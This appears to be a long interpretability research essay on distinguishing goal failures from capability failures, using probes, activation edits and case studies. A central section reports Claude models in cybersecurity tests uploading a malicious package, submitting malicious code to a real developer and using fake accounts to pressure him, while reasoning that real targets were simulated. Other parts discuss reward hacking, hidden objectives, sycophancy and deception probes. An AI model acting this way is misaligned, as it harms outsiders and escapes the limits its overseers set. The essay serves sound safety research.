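A model that has stored the correct answer may still agree with a user's wrong one for reasons other than a wish to please. The user's statement is also evidence, since people who volunteer an answer are often right. In Ying and colleagues' prompts, the users claimed expertise in the subject, such as a PhD in mathematics. A model that gives such claims too much weight has the right goal but misjudges who is reliable, which is a capability failure.

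The opinion heads could affect the answer because the model uses the user's opinion as evidence or because it favors answers that please the user. To tell which, researchers could attribute the same opinion to an equally qualified stranger and have the user ask for an independent check. If the heads still had the same effect, the model would probably be using the opinion as evidence. If their effect depended on whether agreement would please the user, a goal failure would be more likely.

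### Models trained to exploit a reward

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model towards a known proxy. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 for an exercise in which other researchers had to discover a model's hidden objective. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, they trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to conceal those beliefs. Reward models score a language model's outputs during training, and one of the false beliefs was that they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

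*Diff Mining* looked for words whose output scores changed during training. Words such as "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in another of the beliefs) stood out. They reveal the theme of the training, but they come from the model's outputs and do not identify an internal signature. To identify one, researchers would need to find activity that represents the reward model's supposed preference for chocolate while the model writes a recipe. Removing that activity should remove the unsuitable chocolate without otherwise making the recipe worse.

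Two other designs look for internal signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. A classifier then uses sparse-autoencoder features to estimate whether a model is hacking as it writes. Because the two copies had different training, the classifier could learn to tell them apart without learning to detect hacking. Testing it on tasks that the hacking-trained copy does without hacking would help show whether this had happened.

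*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It uses probes to detect whether the model judges a solution correct, whether it expects the solution to earn the proxy reward, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The model assesses the same fixed solutions at every stage of training, so the probes cannot merely be detecting which exploit it wrote. If the model judged its own solution wrong but expected it to pass, submitting it would look like a goal failure, whereas judging a wrong solution correct would suggest a capability failure.

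### One wrong answer with three causes

The findings on hallucination and sycophancy lead to different predictions for a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the table, a probe trained on other questions scores possible answers as right or wrong.

| Cause | Is "Canberra" decodable? | What is active? | Which edit restores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | No, beyond what the wording of the question gives away | The "known" feature, because the name Australia is familiar | None; strengthening the "unknown" feature should only make the model decline |
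| The model slipped after reading wrong answers to other questions | Yes, the probe should score it above Sydney | Activity carried over from the wrong answers, with no signal of a user's opinion | Blocking what the wrong answers contribute |
| The model agreed with the user | Possibly in earlier layers, but not in the late heads that retrieve the answer | Early heads carrying "Sydney" from the user's remark | Silencing those heads |

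Silencing heads adds no information about Canberra, so if the correct answer returns, the model must have had it stored. Copying late activations from a run in which the model answered correctly is weaker evidence, because it could paste in the word "Canberra", which would work even if the model had never learned the answer.

Researchers should also silence the same heads in a model that has not learned the fact. The model should then answer "Sydney" less often, but it should answer "Canberra" no more often than it would if the user had not offered an opinion.

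Researchers also need to compare an edit that restores a correct answer with random edits, because an uncertain model may change its answer after any disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker strengthened a signal for "unknown" on questions that three models got wrong but had answered correctly in at least one other attempt. This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers, while random edits with the same side effects on unrelated text corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

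### When a probe finds an answer the model does not use

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the correct total when the model got a sum wrong. This raises the familiar concern that a probe may compute the answer itself, since these probes may have read the numbers from the activations and learned to add them.

Clues in the text can mislead researchers too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted whether it was correct at least as well as probes on the model's activations. The study then removed such clues by using puzzles about an ant moving on a grid, where each wrong answer was the correct final position for another puzzle. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths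 too long for the model to track, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. A probe can therefore predict correctness better than the output measure, but most of that advantage disappears when the model cannot do the task.

The correct answer could also be present in the network without affecting its output. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. But pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing them along a simpler direction, the average difference between activations for true and false answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering along a truth direction that worked across many subjects slightly worsened the model's answers.

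How much this matters depends on the suspected cause. If the model has slipped, researchers should expect to find an unused answer. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers in which a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases that the model got wrong. To show that the model can use such an answer, researchers can give it the same question in a different prompt, as Simhi and colleagues did. If it answers Canberra once the wrong examples are removed, it has the fact and can use it. The probe adds evidence that the fact was still present when the model answered Sydney.

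Sycophancy requires stronger evidence, because we have to show that the user's opinion changed the answer. Even a perfect probe that decoded "Canberra" from the model's activations would not establish this. Silencing the attention heads that carry the opinion tests it directly, and can work even if no probe finds the correct answer beforehand.

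## Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

A language model that repeats a user's wrong answer may have misjudged the evidence, or it may be trying to please the user. A similar dispute arose in 2026 over versions of Anthropic's model Claude that broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information (the flag). Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

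Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). (The harness is the software that runs a test.) On this account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the exercise. A month later, TechSpot reported, Anthropic still blamed a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

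On September 9, Anthropic published a new diagnosis that identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The July diagnosis describes a capability failure, because the models misunderstood their surroundings. The September diagnosis is closer to a goal failure. The designers wanted the models to find the flag without harming outsiders. In a sealed simulation, the proxy goal "find the flag" leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal, because there are no outsiders to harm.

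A simple decision rule shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that its target is real, B the value it places on finding the flag, and H the weight it gives to harming a real target. It attacks if

p < B / H.

If H is ten times B, the model attacks whenever it puts p below 10%. An attack could therefore come from a false belief (p was too low) or a wrong priority (H was too low). To tell which, researchers can change the evidence about the target and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

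### The same evidence in and out of context

The dispute is mostly about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that certify secure connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A model whose training data ended before 2026 could make both mistakes honestly.

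To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

This comparison overstates the bias, because the copies saw the outputs without the preceding context. The original model had read that it was in a simulation, and it was reasonable to give that some weight. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original instructions but not the model's later reasoning and actions.

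Another experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The instructions had not changed, and signs that the internet was real kept accumulating, so neither can explain the fall.

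The model's history is a more likely cause. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. After the second compaction in this run, the share of answers acknowledging a possible real-world effect jumped to about 40%.

The answers also depended on how researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. In 56% of the cases where it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. These contradictions make its stated estimates a poor guide to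 p.

### Editing the transcript

Anthropic then restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what they had just seen. Another Claude model simulated the responses to their later actions, so the replays did not touch real systems.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that it was on the real internet, such as genuine certificate details. With these signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, much as it did without the edit. If it had done so mainly because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, correcting that belief should have reduced these actions more.

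However, the edit may have corrected the belief only slightly. A model can write that a target "might" be real while thinking this unlikely. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with the added signs and 10% without them, and the error bars overlapped. So p may have risen but stayed below the level at which the model would stop.

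Stronger evidence did change its behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The prospect of real harm therefore affected its choices to some extent. This fits a model that avoids harm it is certain of but is too willing to risk harm it considers possible.

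A reminder about the limits of the task became less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The permitted targets did not change during those turns. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model tends to continue what it is already doing.

The other two models it studied in depth responded differently.

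| Model | What it said about the target | Effect of evidence that the target was real | Edit that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | More hedging, but similar actions | A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Backed off in 5.5% of replays with the company's real name, 0% with a fictitious one | A statement at the start of its reasoning that the target was real |
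| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Almost none: it acted against the target in 69% of replays before the edit and 67% after | A message that access was prohibited |

The research model comes closest to fitting the July diagnosis, because its conclusion about whether the situation was real determined what it did. Opus 4.7 doesn't fit that diagnosis well, since it correctly identified the company as real. Its mistake was about permission, and it almost never questioned whether it had any. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

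### Reading the models' activations

Anthropic also read activations from the runs by Mythos 5 and the research model. Its main tool was the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA translates activations into a paragraph of English and then back into activations. If the reconstructed activations are close to the originals, the paragraph must have preserved much of their information. People can read the paragraph directly, whereas they have to name the features of a sparse autoencoder.

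The paragraph can contain false statements and still preserve enough information to rebuild the activations. Anthropic warns that NLAs sometimes invent things.

Before the incidents, researchers had used NLAs to find unspoken suspicions of being tested. In one evaluation, Claude has an opportunity to blackmail someone. In runs where it declined and wrote nothing about a test, Anthropic found NLA explanations such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, NLAs indicated that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A tool that invented such suspicions at random would not produce this contrast, although benchmark problems and ordinary conversations differ in other ways.

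Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods. They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic used NLAs to look for the opposite thought, that the environment was real, in a model that kept saying it was simulated. Anthropic found 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA text indicated that something was real, although the model's surrounding text did not. For example, the model described a payment page as simulated while the NLA text described a real page from the payment company Stripe.

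This may be a hidden belief or a description of the page, which was real. It would help to know how often NLAs produce the same signal when a model is in a convincing simulation. If the rate is similar, the 19% is little evidence of a hidden belief.

A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the lens detected a signal for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in comparison text, even though the model had not written any such words. This is consistent with unspoken doubt, but the difference is small.

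Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were inventing excuses. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, NLAs repeatedly described its text as rationalization. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so an NLA explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" could just be describing the text.

The researchers checked answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. They found a stable rationalization signal in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers in which the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison group may have been small. If it contained only the 15 other answers to the same question, a signal this rare would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance.

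Both tools only read activations, and neither tests whether the apparent doubt affects behaviour. Anthropic considers the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The revised diagnosis therefore rests mainly on behaviour, including the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

### The UK incident

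Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it.

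Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an independent report published alongside Anthropic's assessment. They took the summary from a compaction just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and applied up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the developer.

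After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

The model could therefore reach the right judgement when asked, but did not act on it during the task. This resembles the language models that stated a fact correctly in one prompt but got it wrong in another. One explanation is that the model made the judgement only when asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacks in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests included explicit reasoning about real harm. The gap between answers and actions also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8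 and Opus 5.

AISI's case, like Anthropic's revised diagnosis, rests mainly on behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and answers, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. They also shared findings with Anthropic during the investigation, so the agreement between the two reports is not fully independent. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents Anthropic disclosed, and AISI is giving it access to the UK transcripts.

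According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because training improved them or because they became better at detecting that they were being tested.

In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 (2% of runs) to write that the exercise might be a test of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not attribute the improvement to better alignment.

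Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, including impossible tasks where only giving up earns a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both scores come from simulated tests, so part of the gap could come from one version being more aware that it was being tested.

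### When a goal shapes a belief

Järviniemi and colleagues call the problem "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the developer was an AI agent, though human developers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain them.

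In the decision rule, p should depend only on the evidence. In motivated reasoning, p also depends on B, so the more the model values finishing the task, the less likely it thinks the target is to be real. The resulting belief may be sincere and may affect what the model does, but the goal helped produce it.

A habit from training could produce similar mistakes without such a motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming that they are in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Like the CoinRun agent that never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, Mythos 5 may have had little need to distinguish real systems from simulated ones. A false belief that came only from this habit would be an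 ordinary capability failure.

Researchers could test the two explanations by reversing the incentive. Suppose they tell the model to continue only if its target is real. A model with a fixed habit should still conclude that the target is simulated, and stop. A model engaged in motivated reasoning should start finding reasons to think the target is real.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end an impossible task without a penalty. When its original target shut down, the model quit within four turns in every replay. This suggests that pressure to finish contributed to the attacks, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model's beliefs changed.

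Correcting a false belief may also fix the problem only temporarily. When researchers gave the research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. Motivated misjudgement therefore combines the two kinds of failure. The model has a false belief about its surroundings, as in a capability failure, but its excessive drive to finish the task can produce another false belief after someone corrects the first. How to classify such a case depends partly on whether goals and capabilities are separate in the network.

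A probe could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers would train it to detect whether a system is real, using sessions where they know the answer, and then apply it throughout a run like Mythos 5's. If the habit from training were responsible, the probe should indicate a simulation from the start. If the model's motives changed its belief, the probe should first indicate a real system, then switch to a simulation after the model commits to an attack. If the probe kept indicating a real system while the model wrote that it was simulated, the model probably would not believe what it wrote. Researchers could then strengthen the activity for "real" and see whether the attack stopped.

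## How far internal evidence can classify a failure

Researchers have found much more internal evidence in some failed networks than in others, and only some researchers altered what they found to test whether it mattered.

| System | Failure | What researchers located | Did they change it? | Did they know the diagnosis beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent | Runs past a moved coin | Different proxies in the policy and value outputs | No | No, they inferred it from behaviour |
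| Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent | Hits buzzsaws | A feature for buzzsaws | Yes, removing it caused the deaths | Yes, they caused the fault |
| Mini and colleagues' maze agent | Goes to the corner instead of the cheese | Eleven channels that track the cheese | Yes, which partly redirected the agent | No, they inferred it from behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues' target, KataGo | Loses groups that form a ring | A few channels that change when the ring closes | No | No |
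| Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent | Blocks a corridor | Planned paths for the player and boxes | Yes, adding a missing step often solved the level | No, but they designed the levels to need a long plan |
| Leela Chess Zero | Rejects winning sacrifices | The correct move in middle layers, then a growing preference for safety | Yes, which recovered most of the puzzles | No |
| Arghal and colleagues' language model | Takes wrong turns in a grid | A rough map of the grid | Yes, but only patching every layer had an effect | No |
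| Simhi and colleagues' language models | Answer wrongly from ignorance or after a misleading prompt | A weak signal of the cause | They changed the prompt instead | Mostly, from repeated questioning |
| Language models that agree with users | Repeat a user's wrong answer | Attention heads that carry the user's opinion | Yes, which removed most of the sycophancy in one model | Partly: the models could answer correctly, but it was unclear why they agreed |
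| Claude Mythos 5 | Attacks real systems | Weak signs of unspoken doubt | Anthropic edited the transcript instead | No, and Anthropic later revised its diagnosis |

In most of these cases, researchers saw a failure and then looked for its cause, so they had no independent answer to check their diagnosis against. Hilton and colleagues knew the cause of the buzzsaw deaths because they had damaged the network themselves. In no case did researchers deliberately create a goal failure and then reverse it by editing the network's target. Comparing the cases can suggest a test, but it can't show how often that test would be right.

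### Four questions about a failed run

The most convincing diagnoses combine what a probe can read during the failure with what it takes to restore good behaviour. That suggests four questions:

- Can a probe read the relevant fact while the agent is failing?
- Does correcting the network's representation of that fact restore good behaviour?
- Does extra computation restore it?
- Does editing the representation of the target send the agent to the intended goal, with its skills intact?

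Each kind of failure should give a different pattern of answers.

| Evidence | Misperception | Planning failure | Proxy pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the fact | Missing or false | Correct | Usually correct |
| Correcting the fact | Restores good behaviour | Little effect | Little effect |
| Extra computation | Usually little effect | Often helps | The agent reaches the proxy more reliably |
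| Editing the target | Little effect, because the target is already right | Little effect, for the same reason | Redirects the agent to the intended goal |

There are exceptions. An agent that pursues a proxy may never have learned to detect the relevant fact, as with the gridworld network that cannot detect the goal marker. Extra search helped KataGo with rings even though it had probably misjudged the board, so improvement with more computation doesn't prove that planning was at fault. The maze agent chooses each move in a single pass through its network, so there is no obvious way to give it more computation.

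It can also be hard to tell whether a representation encodes a fact or a target, as with the maze agent's cheese channels. To separate the two, one could train an agent to approach the cheese when it sees one signal and avoid it when it sees another. Editing the agent's representation of the cheese's location should then draw the agent toward the new location under the first signal and drive it away under the second. Editing its representation of its own destination should draw it toward the new location under both signals.

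Researchers also need to check that the agent is still skilled. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks this from behaviour, even in a game where the proxy is hard to define. The agent needs keys to open chests, and the test levels have at most three reachable chests. An agent that carries more than three keys is therefore good at collecting keys but collects more than it needs.

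Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran a similar test on agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. These agents have separate outputs for perception, memory, planning and decisions, so the researchers could compare each with a correct output. Substituting correct outputs repaired 81% to 97% of the failures.

However, their method has no category for a wrong goal. It measures planning errors by comparing the agent's planned route with the correct route, so an agent that planned a perfect route to the wrong room would appear to have a planning fault. Researchers with access to every part of an agent can still miss a goal failure if they don't test for one.

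### An invented example

A hypothetical warehouse robot is trained to deliver parcels to whichever bay has a green light. In training, the light is nearly always above bay 3. When the light is later above bay 1, the robot steers neatly around the shelves but delivers to bay 3. In this example, researchers study 100 such failures.

A probe reads "light above bay 1" in 94 of the runs. Rewriting the light's position as bay 1 changes the outcome in only three runs, about as many as random edits do. Letting the network compute for longer before the robot moves has no effect. The researchers then find late activity that matches the robot's destination and replace it with activity from a run towards bay 1. The robot now delivers to bay 1 in 81 runs and still avoids the shelves.

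This pattern fits proxy pursuit, but the late activity might encode "turn left" instead of "bay 1". The researchers can check by starting the robot on the other side of the warehouse. If the activity encodes "bay 1", the same edit should now make the robot turn right.

Now suppose that doubling the strength of the light signal also sends the robot to bay 1, in 55 runs. Perhaps the original signal was too weak for later layers to use, although a probe could read it. Its strength may instead have been normal, and doubling it made the light outweigh a learned tendency to go to bay 3.

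The researchers could compare the signal with its usual strength in training. If it was weaker than usual in the failed runs, and restoring its usual strength fixes them, the robot had a perceptual failure. If the signal was already at its usual strength and only an abnormally strong one fixes the runs, a competing target is more likely. If restoring the usual strength fixes 25 runs and the other 30 need more, the failures probably have mixed causes. That result could also mean that the network has no separate representation of its target.

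### Facts that a probe finds but the network ignores

The test starts with a probe, which can find information that has no effect on behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the activity that the probes relied on had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the networks' attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse.

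A probe can also fail to find information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet patching changed the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a fact.

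*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect something that only accompanies the property of interest, and that a powerful enough probe can fit noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

The study by Arghal and colleagues comes closest to running the first part of the test, but its estimate that a faulty map explains over half of the model's wrong moves may be unreliable. About 87% of all moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately showed what the model used, the moves should fit it at least as well as they fit the true grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that forcing the probe to choose a single location for the agent and the goal discarded the model's uncertainty.

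Timing also matters. The decoded maps were about 75% accurate before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards. A researcher who looked only at the later activations might conclude that the model had never registered the layout.

The best safeguard is to use the probe to choose an edit to the network, then check whether the edit changes behavior. In Sokoban, edits along the probes' directions changed the agent's route, which is much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone.

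### Edits that put the network in an unnatural state

Edits have their own problems. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how combining two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a network's normal states for some category fill a circle of radius r. One state lies at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

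√(r² + r²) = 1.41r.

The new state is well outside the circle, although each number in it is normal. Copying a few channels from one maze into another could have the same effect.

Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce states outside the normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and that pathway might produce the behaviour the researchers expected.

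In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so any edit that depended on them had worked for the wrong reason. When an algorithm searched for edits that changed the model's choice of "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successful edits relied mainly on the most easily detected kinds of planted pathway.

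Checking how far an edited activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify these false successes. Holding later units within their ranges from ordinary runs and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better. This check worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but much less well when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

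Their results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units going out of range. The exception was a grammar test on a Qwen model, where the figure was about 30%, but the researchers had barred the search algorithm from the directions the model most obviously uses. Edits that copy natural activations therefore deserve more trust than edits optimised by an algorithm to produce a particular answer.

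### Backup circuits that hide an effect

An edit may also fail because another part of the network does the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Silencing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

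To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of silencing each head, first with the main heads working and then with them silenced. Silencing a backup has a much larger effect in the second case. Testing heads only in the intact network could therefore lead someone to mistake a backup for an irrelevant part.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many apparent backups were active all along. The paper studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer, while other units pushed against it. Removing the main neurons' signal also removes some of this opposition, which can look like a backup switching on.

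One deletion cannot distinguish these explanations, so they varied the signal in steps. They set λ to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed signal. In this range, the contribution of most of the units they tested roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ.

Here a is the unit's contribution when the main signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A negative γ means the unit counteracts the main neurons. If a backup switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump.

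For the four-question test, a successful edit is therefore more informative than a failed one. In the maze agent, for example, an edit of the eleven channels might fail only because other circuits were still tracking the cheese. Researchers should repeat a failed edit at several strengths and on several components at once before concluding that the representation doesn't matter.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

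Minimal pairs can change several things at once. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Changing "ally" to "rival" in the prompt alters a single word, but it also changes the answer the model should give and the letter it should answer with. A difference in activations could reflect any of these changes.

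Jayabahu separated the letter from the answer by changing the code at random on every trial. Researchers can do the same in other settings by using several sets of pairs. In Go, for example, one set could pair positions that differ in whether a ring is closed but not in who is winning, and another could pair positions that differ in who is winning but don't involve a ring.

How well a probe works can depend mostly on the pair of instructions used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked.

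### Probes that fail under the shift

Jayabahu's game also shows that a probe can fail in just the conditions where researchers need it. One probe was trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies. When it was applied to conversations with rivals, in a model that had learned to lie for reward, its AUROC was 0.006, far below chance. Because the probe was almost always backwards rather than random, this result does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

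A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The original probe was trained only on conversations with allies, where the true number and the expected answer were always the same, so its training data could not separate the two. The comparison is limited because the better probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

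The same problem is inherent in goal failures, because the proxy and the intended goal coincided in training. A coin probe trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels might detect the end wall instead. Moving the coin would then cause the probe to fail in the same way as the agent.

Other studies find large drops in probe scores under less artificial shifts. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar data, but the reported scores across two unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.571 to 0.722. Most of the probes still did well on the unfamiliar dataset that resembled their training data and poorly on the other.

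Training a probe on more varied examples often helps. When Ying and colleagues trained one on all their types of truth and lying, it did well on every type, including the sycophantic answers on which probes for ordinary truth had failed. But researchers then need labelled examples of the failure they are trying to diagnose. They can get some by building levels where the proxy and the goal differ, as long as they keep other such levels for testing.

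### When one kind of failure is rare

Even a probe that keeps its accuracy can mislead if one diagnosis is much rarer than the other. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90% of goal failures and 90% of capability failures, and that 1,000 failures include 20 goal failures and 980 capability failures. The probe would correctly label 18 of the goal failures, but it would also mislabel 98 capability failures as goal failures. Only about 16% of the failures it labeled as goal failures would actually be goal failures.

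| True cause | Number | Classified as goal failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goal failure | 20 | 18 |
| Capability failure | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 |

The classifier labels 116 failures as goal failures, but only 18 of them, or about 16%, are. If goal failures and skill failures were equally common, 90% of the failures it labels as goal failures would be.

Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads shows the same effect with real data. Only eight of the 141 candidates were documented backups, and although the method had an AUROC of 0.941, its average precision was 0.557. If we go down the ranking and stop at each documented backup, on average about 56% of the heads seen so far are documented backups.

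Stronger evidence can overcome a low base rate. With a prior of 2%, the odds of 36 to 1 from the twelve-move gridworld path would give only a 42% probability of an agent. Langosco and colleagues' scripted goal failure favoured an agent by about eight million to one, which would leave almost no doubt even with the same prior.

A second test also helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If researchers applied another 90% accurate test to the 116 flagged failures, it should still flag about 16 of the 18 goal failures and 10 of the 98 capability failures, raising the share of flags that are correct to about 62%. A second probe trained on the same data as the first would probably share many of its errors and help much less, so an edit to the target would be a better second test.

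Researchers know neither the base rate nor the accuracy of the test. To measure the accuracy, they could train some agents to pursue a known proxy and damage the perception or planning of others. A separate team could then apply the four questions without knowing which agents were which. Researchers would still have to estimate the base rate from failures in real use.

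## Whether goals and capabilities are separate parts of a network

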